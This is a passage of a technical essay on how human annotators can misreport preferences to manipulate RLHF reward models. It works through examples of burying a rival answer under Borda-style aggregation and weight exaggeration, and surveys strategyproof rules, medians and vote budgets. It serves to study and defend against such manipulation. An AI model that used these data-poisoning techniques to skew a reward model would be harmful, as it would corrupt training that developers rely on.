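where $p(A,c)$ is the share of comparisons that A wins against $c$. The wins that the model predicts for each answer must add up to the wins that annotators gave it. An answer with more wins therefore needs a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any reward. For a small panel, the same ranking holds exactly if every pair gets the same number of comparisons.

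Borda rankings can differ from both the average utility and the majority's view, even if everyone is honest. In an example from the proofs, 60% of annotators value A, B and C at 10, 3 and 2, 30% value them at 0, 3 and 2, and 10% value them at 0, 1 and 2. A has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, so B's win rates add up to 1.3 and A's to 1.2, and the reward model puts B first. A model fitted to honest numerical ratings by least squares would put A first.

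Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded in late 2023 that annotators may have a reason to misreport, because Borda elections are well known to give voters one. Their paper was the first to make this point about reward models, although other researchers had already linked Bradley-Terry fitting to Borda without considering hidden context. They inferred the incentive from voting theory and did not measure how large it was or whether annotators acted on it.

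### Burying a rival with binary labels

Suppose five annotators each compare every pair of three answers once. Three rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. The two who prefer B then falsely report the ranking B, C, A.

| | Honest labels | After two annotators misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| A against C | 5 to 0 | 3 to 2 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 | 5 to 0 |
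| Total wins for A, B and C | 8, 7, 0 | 6, 7, 2 |

The two annotators each change one label, from "A is better than C" to "C is better than A". With honest labels, A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's. With the false labels, the best-fitting reward for B is 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time. The five labels comparing A with B haven't changed, and three of them favour A.

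The two annotators have exaggerated the gap between B and A without stating how strongly they prefer B. In their honest ranking, A is one place below B. They put A two places below by ranking a weak answer between these two strong ones. If only one of them does this, A and B tie with 7 wins each.

A larger panel doesn't remove the opportunity. Let a share $f$ of annotators prefer B while the rest prefer A, and let there be $k$ weak answers that everybody honestly puts last. If B's supporters place all the weak answers above A, and the others stay honest, B comes first when

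$$f > \frac{1}{k+2}.$$

With honest labels, B needs the support of more than half the panel. If its supporters misreport, B needs more than a third when there is one weak answer, and more than a twelfth when there are ten. Misreporting has the most effect when the dataset contains many poor answers, because most comparisons are then between a good answer and a poor one, and a dishonest annotator can mislabel them.

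A's supporters can also misreport, by claiming to rank the answers A, C, B. A then has 6 wins, B has 4 and C has 5. A is first again, but C now has a higher reward than B, even though all five annotators think C is the worst answer. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to prefer answers like C to answers like B.

Kleine Buening and colleagues later proved how much harm a single strategic annotator could do in the worst case. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review research that treats choosing a loss function as choosing a voting rule, including losses that approximate rules based on pairwise majorities instead of the Borda count. They also note that people who understand the rule could influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide as well as how to label them.

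### What limits the manipulation

Random assignment of pairs prevents annotators from choosing which comparisons they label. An annotator who could pick her own pairs might compare A only with C, again and again, but with random assignment she may never see that pair. Random assignment does little against a group, however. If two fifths of a panel would report that C beats A, then about two fifths of the labels on that pair will favor C, whichever members receive it.

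A bigger obstacle is that annotators often see only two answers to a prompt, as they did for both Nvidia datasets, so they have no third answer to place between them. They would instead have to misreport their view of a kind of answer, for example by marking formal answers below rambling ones on many prompts, and rely on the reward model to generalise. This takes more planning than changing one label.

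With many annotators, each has less influence and so less motive to misreport, even though the group's power stays the same. More people also have to misreport to change the result. If 40% of a large panel prefer B and there is one weak answer, B wins only if more than half of its supporters misreport. If they can't coordinate, each has to think of the strategy herself and decide that it is worth the effort.

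A developer can also combine the labels for each pair before fitting the model. HelpSteer2-Preference averaged the three closest grades, as Nvidia later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, and discarded a comparison if those three were more than two points apart or if their average rounded to zero. In the example, A's three supporters would probably give A similar grades against C, so the two false grades would drop out and A would win both its comparisons. Keeping the three closest grades and discarding only the widely spread comparisons raised a standard measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84.

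When only three people grade a pair, the same procedure lets one strategic annotator remove her colleagues' verdict from the training data, though not reverse it. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so if two annotators favour one answer and the third favours the other, either the grades are too far apart or the average rounds to zero. In both cases, the procedure drops the comparison. On larger panels, honest minorities lose their influence in the same way as dishonest ones.

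Lying is riskier for annotators who don't know the aggregation rule or their colleagues' opinions. Suppose the two annotators who rank the answers B, A, C are wrong about the other three, two of whom rank the answers C, A, B and one A, C, B. Honest labels would give A 6 wins, B 4 and C 5. If the two annotators bury A as before, A gets 4 wins, B 4 and C 7, so C, the answer they like least, wins. An annotator who doesn't know which answers are close competitors can't tell whether her lie will help B or C. But annotators may learn these things over time, especially if the developer publishes his method or lets them use the finished model.

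### Telling lies from disagreement

False labels are hard to detect because two people who pretend to rank the answers B, C, A produce the same labels as two people who really do. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, which can at least reveal disagreement. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when it was trained on both kinds of label, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The rest came from hidden context, which could be a difference in instructions, taste or honesty.

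They also suggest scoring each answer by the low end of its range. In their tests, this made the model less likely to prefer answers to prompts designed to get around its safety training. But annotators who knew about this scoring would have a new reason to misreport, because they could lower an answer's score by making it look controversial.

Inconsistent annotators can distort the results even if they don't misreport strategically. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied two datasets of human feedback and found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency skewed ratings in one direction, so adding more annotators would not have averaged it out.

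## Aggregation rules that leave nothing to gain from misreporting

A developer who can't tell false labels from honest disagreement could instead try to remove annotators' reasons for lying. The safest rule would be strategyproof, meaning that each annotator does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Good strategyproof rules exist when a panel sets a single number, such as the score of one answer. The few that exist for choosing among three or more answers are poor, and those that follow the panel when it is unanimous ignore how strongly annotators feel.

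### Choosing among three or more answers

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the basic theorem. It covers rules that pick a winner without a lottery, allow voters to hold any ranking of the options, and let at least three options win. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

Graded ballots don't avoid the problem. When the other annotators' ballots are fixed, one annotator can bring about only certain winners by changing hers. If honesty is always her best reply, the rule must pick whichever of these she likes best, which depends only on her ranking. The result is therefore the same whether she finds the middle answer nearly as good as the best or nearly worthless.

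Lotteries could distinguish these two annotators, who would choose differently between the middle answer for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. In *Manipulation of schemes that mix voting with chance* (1977), Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule for turning rankings into lotteries is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or choose between two options fixed in advance. If an option that everyone ranks first must also win for certain (unanimity), the only strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, in which the organiser draws one voter, with probabilities fixed beforehand, and picks her favourite.

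In Gibbard's result, voters report only rankings. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that the result also holds when they report utilities. Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen gave a new proof in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (2007). In their model, voters notice a difference in utility only if it exceeds some minimum size, and the possible rules approach random dictatorship as that size shrinks to zero.

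### Why reported intensities drop out

The case of two annotators shows why reporting utilities doesn't help. Assume the rule is strategyproof and never picks an answer when there is another that both annotators prefer, a condition slightly stronger than unanimity. As before, each annotator values her favourite answer at 1, her least favourite at 0 and the middle one at $u$.

1. Suppose her favourite is X, her colleague's is Z, and Y can't win because both prefer the same other answer to it. She wants X to have the highest possible chance, whatever her intensities. If some reports of intensity gave X a better chance than others, she would always send one of those. X's chance must therefore be a fixed number, $\pi_X$. Similarly, if her favourite is Y and X can't win, Y has a fixed chance $\pi_Y$ against Z.
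2. Now suppose she ranks the answers X, Y, Z and her colleague ranks them Z, Y, X, so that Y is a compromise. Let $p(u)$ be Y's chance of winning. At $u = 0$ she likes Y no better than Z, and her expected utility is $\pi_X$.
3. The rule gives her the best lottery on a menu that her own report can't change. When $u$ rises a little, her expected utility rises by $p(u)$ times the increase. At $u = 1$ it has reached $\pi_X$ plus the total of these gains.
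4. At $u = 1$ she likes Y as much as X, and the slightest further change would make Y her favourite. Both annotators would then prefer Y to X, so X couldn't win and her expected utility would be $\pi_Y$. Therefore

$$\pi_X + \int_0^1 p(u)\,du = \pi_Y.$$

5. This means that $\pi_Y$ is at least as large as $\pi_X$. Repeating the argument with X and Y swapped shows that $\pi_X$ is at least as large as $\pi_Y$. They must be equal, so the integral is zero, and the compromise has no chance of winning at any $u$ below 1.

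X therefore wins with a fixed probability and Z wins otherwise, which is random dictatorship. If both annotators value Y at 0.9 and each is equally likely to be the dictator, each has an expected utility of 0.5, although choosing Y would have given both 0.9.

Kim's two-grade rule can pick the compromise because it is only incentive compatible. Its cut-off of 0.707 is right on average over an honest colleague's possible ballots, but not against every ballot. For example, an annotator who knew that her colleague had ranked the answers Z, Y, X and graded Y low would want to grade Y high whenever $u$ was above 0.5.

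A developer could also give up unanimity. He might draw an annotator at random and let her choose between Y for certain and a coin toss between X and Z. If she ranks Y in the middle, it is in her interest to reveal truthfully whether her $u$ is above 0.5. But even if the whole panel ranks X first, X wins at most half the time.

Random dictatorship can do better than a majority vote. On the earlier panel with three mild supporters of A and two strong supporters of B, it picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The expected total is 5 points, compared with 3 under majority voting and 8 for the best choice. The total improves because the minority has a chance of getting its choice, even though the rule doesn't measure how much its members care.

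### Medians for a single score

The impossibility theorems assume that annotators may rank the options in any order. When a panel sets one answer's score, many orders are implausible, because someone whose ideal score is 8 is unlikely to prefer a 2 to a 7. Preferences are single-peaked if each annotator has an ideal score and likes other scores less the further they are from it in either direction.

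Hervé Moulin, in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), showed that the median is then strategyproof. On the panel with ideals 1, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median is 8. The table shows the results each annotator could produce by changing her grade while the others stay honest.

| Ideal | Colleagues' grades | Possible results | Result if she is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 8 |
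| 7 | 1, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 (either annotator) | 1, 7, 8, 9 | 7 to 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 1, 7, 8, 8 | 7 to 8 | 8 |

On any panel of five, an annotator can move the median only between the middle two of her colleagues' four grades. If her ideal lies in that range, reporting it makes it the median. Otherwise, reporting it puts the median at the nearer end of the range, and no other grade would bring the median closer to her ideal. This holds whatever her colleagues report, so she doesn't need to guess their opinions. Groups can't gain either. If the median is 8, annotators with ideals of 1 and 7 both want a lower score, but the median stays at 8 even if both report 0.

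Moulin described a family of such rules, which take the median of the annotators' grades and fixed grades that the developer adds beforehand. The formula for the averaging equilibrium, which gives 7 on this panel, belongs to this family. A developer who worries more about bad answers than about missing good ones could add three 0s and a 10. The median of all nine numbers is then 7, the second-lowest of the annotators' grades. Under this rule, a very low score requires very low grades from at least two annotators.

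The median discards the distances between grades. If the annotator who gave a 1 had given 7.9 instead, the average would have risen from 6.6 to 7.98, but the median would still be 8. She may have given the 1 because she spotted a dangerous error that her colleagues missed, yet the median is the same as if she had given 7.9 over a minor wording problem. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly each annotator wants the score to match her ideal.

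A developer can build medians into a reward model by minimising the absolute differences between scores and grades instead of the squared differences. This protects the scores from misreporting only if the annotators care about the scores themselves.

### Scores that decide a winner

In 2007, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgement, a voting method in which people grade every option and the one with the highest median grade wins, with a further procedure for ties. They defended it in their book *Majority Judgment* (2011). Suppose five annotators grade two answers, P and Q, and the first dislikes both but slightly prefers Q.

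| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Q, honest grades | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Q, first annotator exaggerates | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

With honest grades, P wins by 8 to 7. The first annotator can make Q win by giving it a 10 instead of a 3, which raises its median to 9. She cares about which answer wins, so she prefers a 9 for Q to a 7, even though 9 is further from her honest grade of 3. Her preferences over Q's score are therefore no longer single-peaked, and Moulin's result doesn't apply.

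Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that no method can fully prevent misreporting, but they show that the median limits it. Suppose an annotator honestly gives Q a higher grade than P, although P has the higher median. She can raise Q's median only if her grade for Q is no higher than Q's median, and she can lower P's only if her grade for P is no lower than P's median. Both can't be true, since her grade for P would then be higher than her grade for Q. She can therefore raise Q's median or lower P's, but not both. If a developer compares averages instead, the annotator can do both unless she already gives Q the top grade or P the bottom one.

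Critics object that majority judgement can produce strange winners even when everyone grades honestly. If five annotators give P grades of 10, 9, 5, 3 and 2 and give Q, in the same order, 9, 8, 6, 2 and 1, four of them prefer P, but Q wins with a median of 6 to P's 5. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, in a critique published in 2008, also discuss the no-show paradox, in which voters get a worse result by taking part. Suppose three annotators give P grades of 2, 7 and 7 and Q grades of 0, 6 and 8, so P wins by a median of 7 to 6. Two more annotators then join, and each gives P a 10 and Q a 9. P's median stays at 7 and Q's rises to 8, so Q wins because two people who prefer P took part.

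Defenders reply that grades carry more meaning than head-to-head comparisons, and that a method based on grades shouldn't have to agree with majorities. This is reasonable for a wine competition, which publishes the grades themselves, but less convincing for a reward model, since developers mostly use its scores to make some answers more likely than others.

### What one strategic annotator can do to a policy

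In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, the developer assigns each of $k$ annotators $n$ pairs of answers to label. An annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, which could include length or politeness. The developer knows the features but not the weights. The annotator's labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across the panel, while each annotator wants the policy that is best by her own weights.

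An annotator misreports by adopting false weights and labeling every pair as an honest person with those weights would. This lets her exaggerate without a graded scale. If she would honestly choose the politer of two answers 60% of the time, doubling her weights raises that to 69%, and the developer infers a stronger preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't let her reverse individual labels after drawing them, because that would make lying hard to distinguish from correcting a mistake.

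In one of their examples, two answers differ in two features, such as detail and friendliness. Answer A scores 1/2 on each, and answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on friendliness. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about friendliness, each with a weight of 1. A has a total reward of 1 and B has 3/4, so a developer who maximises the total picks A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, her reported reward for A is 0. A's total falls to 1/2, so B wins, and her true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

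Another example shows how much damage a lie can do. Five annotators report weights of at most 4. Four of them care only about accuracy and the fifth cares only about a second feature, each with a true weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for the second feature and 0.995 for a third feature that nobody cares about. With honest labels, A wins with a total of 3.96, against 0.1 for B. If the fifth annotator pretends to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 4, B's reported total becomes 3.98 and it wins, although its true total is still 0.1. She gains 0.1, and the other four together lose 3.96.

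The lie works because her colleagues' weights are far below the maximum. If each of them gave accuracy a weight of 4, A's total would be 15.8 and she couldn't overturn it. A developer could reduce the danger by rescaling every annotator's weights to the same overall size, but the lie about friendliness would still make B win, by 0.53 to 0.50.

### The price of a strategyproof policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues then show that a strategyproof method can choose an answer far worse than the best one available. They treat each possible answer as a candidate and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves two cases. In the first, the method always picks one annotator's favourite answer. That answer may be worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, while another is worth nearly 1 to everybody. With $k$ annotators, the average reward is then about $1/k$, or 0.2 for five annotators,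 when it could have been nearly 1. In the second, the method chooses between two fixed answers, and both may be worthless to the whole panel.

They conclude that in the worst case any strategyproof method performs $k$ times worse than the best policy, even with unlimited labels. They extend the result to methods that use lotteries, but their proof simplifies Gibbard's theorem by treating every rule that depends on one voter as a dictatorship. Gibbard also allows a rule that selects an annotator at random and then chooses between her two favourite answers by coin toss. In the proof's example, everyone's second choice is the same excellent answer, so this rule would select it half the time. The conclusion probably still holds, because such rules would also do badly in an example where each annotator ranks many personal favourites above the shared answer.

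If no answer has a negative reward, random dictatorship with equal chances never does worse than this bound. Each annotator has a $1/k$ chance of getting her favourite answer, so the expected total reward is at least $1/k$ of the best possible total.

### A median of reward functions

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem in the same spirit as Moulin. They assume that the policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. A chatbot could then be as polite as possible whether its answers were long or short. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate):

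1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from her own labels.
2. Around each estimate, form a set of weights that are also plausible given the limited number of labels.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each annotator and take the median weight for every feature. Do this for all possible combinations.
4. Give each policy the lowest expected reward it gets under any of these medians, and choose the policy for which this figure is highest.

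Suppose first that the developer knows the reported weights exactly. Because he can adjust every feature separately, the best policy has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one. An annotator who wants more politeness can't change a negative median by exaggerating her weight, since it is already positive, and claiming to dislike politeness could only hurt her. Honesty is therefore a best reply whatever the others report. With an odd number of annotators, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

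With a limited number of labels, the guarantee is only approximate. An annotator with a mild preference picks her preferred answers only slightly more often than the others, so the estimate of her weight may have the wrong sign. She can reduce this risk by labelling more consistently than she feels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, her gain from any misreport is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

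where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant. Halving this limit takes about four times as many labels per annotator. The factor $\kappa_i$ is smaller when her assigned pairs cover the features of every policy the developer might choose. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually require good coverage only of the best policy, but a liar could push the result somewhere else entirely. She can't affect $\kappa_i$ herself, because it depends on the pairs and not on her labels.

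The algorithm makes exaggeration harmless, though annotators still have a motive to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an annotator's best strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, though it may inflate its size. Inflation can even help the panel by making the signs easier to estimate. But a developer who wanted to know how strongly annotators felt would get distorted data.

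Kleine Buening and colleagues state in the published paper's abstract that, with suitable coverage, the algorithm approaches the best policy as the numbers of annotators and labels grow. The preprint's proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the panel grows. This is true if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4. The average is +1, so the best policy has as much of the feature as possible. But the median on any large panel is −1, so the majority's weaker preference prevails and the algorithm chooses as little of the feature as possible.

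The number of labels could be another obstacle. One term in the upper bound on the algorithm's error is proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$. To keep that term constant while doubling the panel, the developer needs four times as many labels from each annotator, or eight times as many in total. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice, but the preprint contains no experiments to test this. The preprint also extends the guarantees to tasks with several steps, where annotators compare whole sequences of actions.

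The assumption that features are independent is probably the hardest to meet. More detailed answers tend to be longer, and more cautious ones tend to be less helpful. If a policy has to trade one feature against another, the size of each weight matters again, and raters can gain by misreporting it.

### Voting on each choice a model faces

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid this assumption. They ignore the problem of estimating preferences from limited data and ask which strategyproof rules exist once people have reported their weights. A deployed model in their setting faces many choices between two answers. For a choice $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two answers' features and $q_z$ the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is the average over all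 choices of

$$\left(q_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\alpha_z.$$

Impact is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measure how far the model's choices favour each feature compared with tossing a coin. An annotator's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. Each annotator is therefore equally well off under two models with the same impact, even if the models make different choices.

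The possible impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each annotator in effect faces a menu of impacts that her own report can't change, and the rule gives her the best one. This result covers all strategyproof rules but gives no method for building one, so they turn to a simpler family.

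In voting by issues, each choice the model might face is a separate election. An annotator's weights determine which of the two answers she prefers, and the rule uses only that preference. The developer can set $q_z$ by any formula that never lowers an answer's chance when that answer gains a vote and that always selects an answer every annotator votes for. Such a rule is strategyproof because an annotator's welfare is a sum over choices and each of her votes affects only one term, so she can do no better than vote for the answer she prefers in every election.

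If three out of five annotators prefer the first answer, a majority rule makes the model pick it every time. Another rule makes the model pick it with a probability equal to its share of the vote, 60%. When the developer uses vote shares for every choice, with fixed weights for the annotators, the rule has the same effect as random dictatorship, where he draws an annotator at random for each choice and follows her preference.

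Majority voting on each choice is strategyproof and respects unanimity, but it isn't a random dictatorship. This doesn't contradict Hylland's theorem, which assumes people can have any preferences over the possible outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that welfare adds up across choices, which excludes someone who wants a long answer to one question only if another answer is short. They cite a 2002 paper in which Dutta, Peters and Sen derived random dictatorship for single-peaked preferences over a convex set, another broad class. Additive preferences are a narrower class, so more rules can be strategyproof and respect unanimity.

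A developer can replace the lottery with a single model whose answers vary randomly, rather than training a separate model for each annotator. With few exceptions, suitable parameters give every annotator the same expected welfare as random dictatorship. In the exceptional cases, a single model can come as close to that welfare as the developer likes.

When a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, random dictatorship mostly follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. The limit of $1/k$ no longer applies because they measure welfare relative to a coin toss, and a person can end up worse off than with a coin toss.

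### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find a case in which ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, is strategyproof. If annotators always pick the answer they prefer, and the model later faces the same mix of choices as in training, fitting a Bradley-Terry model has the same effect as using vote shares. If each annotator also labels the same share of every kind of choice, the method is equivalent to random dictatorship, which is strategyproof.

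Annotators who choose less consistently do have a reason to lie. If one of five annotators would honestly pick an answer 60% of the time, she can raise its share of the labels by 8 percentage points by always picking it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator always gains by reporting larger weights, so her best reply is to label as if she were certain of everything. If all annotators do this, the result is again random dictatorship, and the labels no longer show who cared more.

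Whether annotators gain from misreporting depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In the earlier example, two of five annotators falsely ranked a weak answer, C, above A so that their favourite, B, would get the highest reward. The lie helps them if the developer trains a policy to give only the highest-reward answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume that the deployed model keeps facing the same pairs of answers and chooses between them at random, with the fitted probabilities. The lie would then make the model pick C over A more often, and the two annotators would lose more than they gained. Since RLHF pushes a policy towards high-reward answers, the strategyproof case is probably a poor guide to most chatbots.

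One study compared several rules on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, some people did worse than under a coin toss whether the model maximised total welfare, followed ordinary RLHF or used random dictatorship. Across the four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because none of them had the extreme pattern of a passionate minority and an indifferent majority. When choices were nearly deterministic, welfare also varied less between people under random dictatorship than under the other rules. The comparisons assumed that people chose honestly, so they measure the welfare lost by using a strategyproof rule but not how much lying it would prevent.

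The researchers also describe a rule that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. It gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below that minimum. They don't claim that the rule is strategyproof, and an annotator could have a reason to misstate her preferences so that she seems to need the extra weight.

Voting by issues gives an annotator as much influence over a choice between two greetings as over a choice between two pieces of medical advice. She can't give up the first vote to strengthen the second, though she might gladly do so.

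## Giving annotators a limited budget of votes

An annotator who can call any answer "much better" without giving anything up has no reason to save the phrase for the answers she cares about most. A developer can give her a reason by limiting the total strength of preference she can express over many prompts. Any strength she uses on greetings is then unavailable for medical advice, so the scheme doesn't need monetary incentives.

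### Quotas for each grade

The simplest budget fixes how often an annotator may give each grade. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows how much such quotas can achieve. In its main example, two people choose between options A and B. Each prefers one option with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four combinations of preferred option and strength are equally likely. The organiser wants to choose the option with the greater total strength of preference and tosses a coin if the totals are equal. This fails with a single decision because both people would always claim a strength of 2.

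Now suppose they make 100 such decisions and each has to report "strongly A", "weakly A", "weakly B" and "strongly B" exactly 25 times. If an annotator's colleague is honest, he agrees with her half the time, and then the strength of her report doesn't matter. When he disagrees, she gets her way 75% of the time with a strong report and 25% of the time with a weak one. A strong report therefore raises her overall chance of getting her way by 25 percentage points on any pair, so she gains most by using her strong reports on the pairs that are worth 2 to her.

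The quota sometimes forces an annotator to misreport. If the developer fixes only the number of strong reports, at half of all pairs, an annotator who feels strongly about 54 of 100 pairs has to call four of them weak. On average, she must misreport about 4% of 100 pairs, but only 0.4% of 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that, in general, the share of forced misreports falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of decisions.

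Their theorem covers any target rule that is efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's. As the number of linked decisions grows, there is an equilibrium in which people lie only about as often as the quota forces them to, and the outcomes almost always match the target. Every other equilibrium gives people nearly the same expected utility, and the most a group can gain by colluding shrinks to zero. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound on the number of lies, but the share of lies still goes to zero under the new, looser bound. Börgers and Postl's obstacle to full efficiency in a single decision therefore shrinks as more decisions are linked.

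To set the quotas, though, the developer must know how often each annotator has preferences of each strength. If he requires strong reports on half of 100 pairs and an annotator feels strongly about only 20, she has to report 30 weak preferences as strong. He could estimate the right share from her earlier grades, but if she expected this, she would have a reason to exaggerate those grades.

The theorem also assumes that preferences are independent across people and decisions. With three or more people, the mechanism checks for groups whose reports match more often than independent preferences would produce, and replaces those reports with random ones. On an annotation panel, this could replace the reports of several honest people who noticed the same factual error.

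### Bonus votes

In storable votes, a scheme devised by the economist Alessandra Casella, each voter gets a regular vote on each of several yes-or-no decisions, plus one or more bonus votes to add where she likes. The organiser doesn't need to know how intensities are distributed, but his aim is also more modest, only to improve on majority voting. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) describes the scheme as very similar to Rafael Hortala-Vallve's qualitative voting, which gives each voter a stock of votes to distribute among the decisions.

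Suppose two annotators disagree about two pairs. The first values getting her way at 2 on one pair and 1 on the other, and the second has the opposite priorities. If each has one vote per pair, both pairs tie, coin tosses settle them, and each annotator expects 1.5. If they can move votes between pairs, each puts both votes on the pair she cares about more and gets 2.

In a large electorate, a voter with several bonus votes does best to put them all on one decision, so the organiser may as well give her a single bonus vote. On a small panel, the best strategy is harder to work out. In laboratory experiments by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*), participants cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them but didn't follow the equilibrium exactly. Their total benefit was still very close to what the theory predicted.

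### Why the cost should be quadratic

A bonus vote shows which prompt an annotator cares about most, but not by how much. To learn more, a developer might give her 10 votes to divide among prompts. Suppose she cares about two prompts with intensities of 3 and 4, and each vote raises her chance of success by the same amount on either prompt. Each vote then benefits her more on the second prompt, so she casts all 10 there.

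Under quadratic voting, casting $v$ votes on a prompt costs $v^2$ credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the last. If $w_k$ is her intensity on prompt $k$ and $v_k$ the number of votes she casts there, an extra credit buys influence worth about $w_k/(2v_k)$ to her. She gains by moving credits between prompts until this figure is the same for all of them, which happens when her votes are proportional to her intensities. With a budget of $B$ credits, she casts

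$$v_k = \sqrt{B}\,\frac{w_k}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \cdots}}.$$

If her intensities are 3 and 4 and she has 100 credits, this gives 6 and 8 votes, which use 36 and 64 credits. The table compares some alternatives. The value of her influence is the number of votes on each prompt times its intensity, summed over both prompts.

| Votes on the two prompts | Credits spent | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
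| 6 and 8 | 100 | 50 |
| 7 and 7 | 98 | 49 |
| 8 and 6 | 100 | 48 |
| 0 and 10 | 100 | 40 |

An annotator who puts her whole budget on one prompt loses a fifth of the value, but small errors reduce it by almost nothing. A quadratic budget therefore discourages gross exaggeration much more than carelessness.

Votes are proportional to intensity only when their cost is quadratic, because only then does the cost of an extra vote rise linearly with the number already bought. If $v$ votes cost $v^3$ credits, an annotator would give only twice as many votes to a prompt that mattered four times as much.

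### When votes stay proportional to intensity

The derivation assumes that every vote has the same influence. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, asked whether this holds in equilibrium. In their model, voters have private preference intensities and use money to buy votes on a single decision between two options.

If intensities for and against average out to zero, the number of votes each person buys becomes nearly proportional to her intensity as the electorate grows. That number also falls, by about half when the electorate is 16 times as large.

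If the average favours one option, nearly all voters still follow the proportional rule, and that option's lead settles near a fixed number of votes, however many people take part. When the result changes sharply around a tie, a voter whose opposition is close to the strongest possible may instead find it worth buying enough votes to overturn the lead alone. Lalley and Weyl call such voters extremists. The chance that the electorate contains one is inversely proportional to the number of voters, so the expected loss of welfare still approaches zero as the electorate grows.

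A fixed budget stops an extremist from buying a landslide, since 100 credits buy at most 10 votes on one prompt. But these results don't necessarily apply to budgets. Casella and Sanchez noted that there was no equilibrium theory for quadratic voting over several decisions, only a simple model that assumes constant influence. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, later formalised a fixed-budget version for a single election with several options. They found that a voter can sometimes gain by giving another option more votes than her favourite, so a budget doesn't eliminate strategic voting when there are three or more answers.

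In annotation, a vote probably doesn't have the same influence on every prompt, because some prompts are closer contests than others. Suppose the annotator with intensities of 3 and 4 thinks a vote is twice as likely to matter on the first prompt. She then acts as if her intensities were 6 and 4, and casts about 8.3 and 5.5 votes. A developer who read these votes as her intensities would wrongly conclude that she cared more about the first prompt.

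A developer can make every vote equally powerful, regardless of how other annotators vote, by choosing between answers by lottery. With five annotators and 100 credits each, he could start each answer in a pair at a 50% chance and shift the odds by one percentage point per vote. If an annotator's welfare is additive across prompts and she can cast fractional votes, the scheme would be strategyproof, and she would do best to vote in proportion to the strength of her preferences. But if all five annotators mildly preferred the same answer and cast two votes each, it would win only 60% of the time.

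The next table compares the designs when the answer with the highest vote total wins. It assumes a large panel, four pairs of answers, and annotators who are equally likely to prefer either answer in each pair. Their preference intensities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The figures show the total gain over choosing by coin toss, with ordinary majority voting set to 100.

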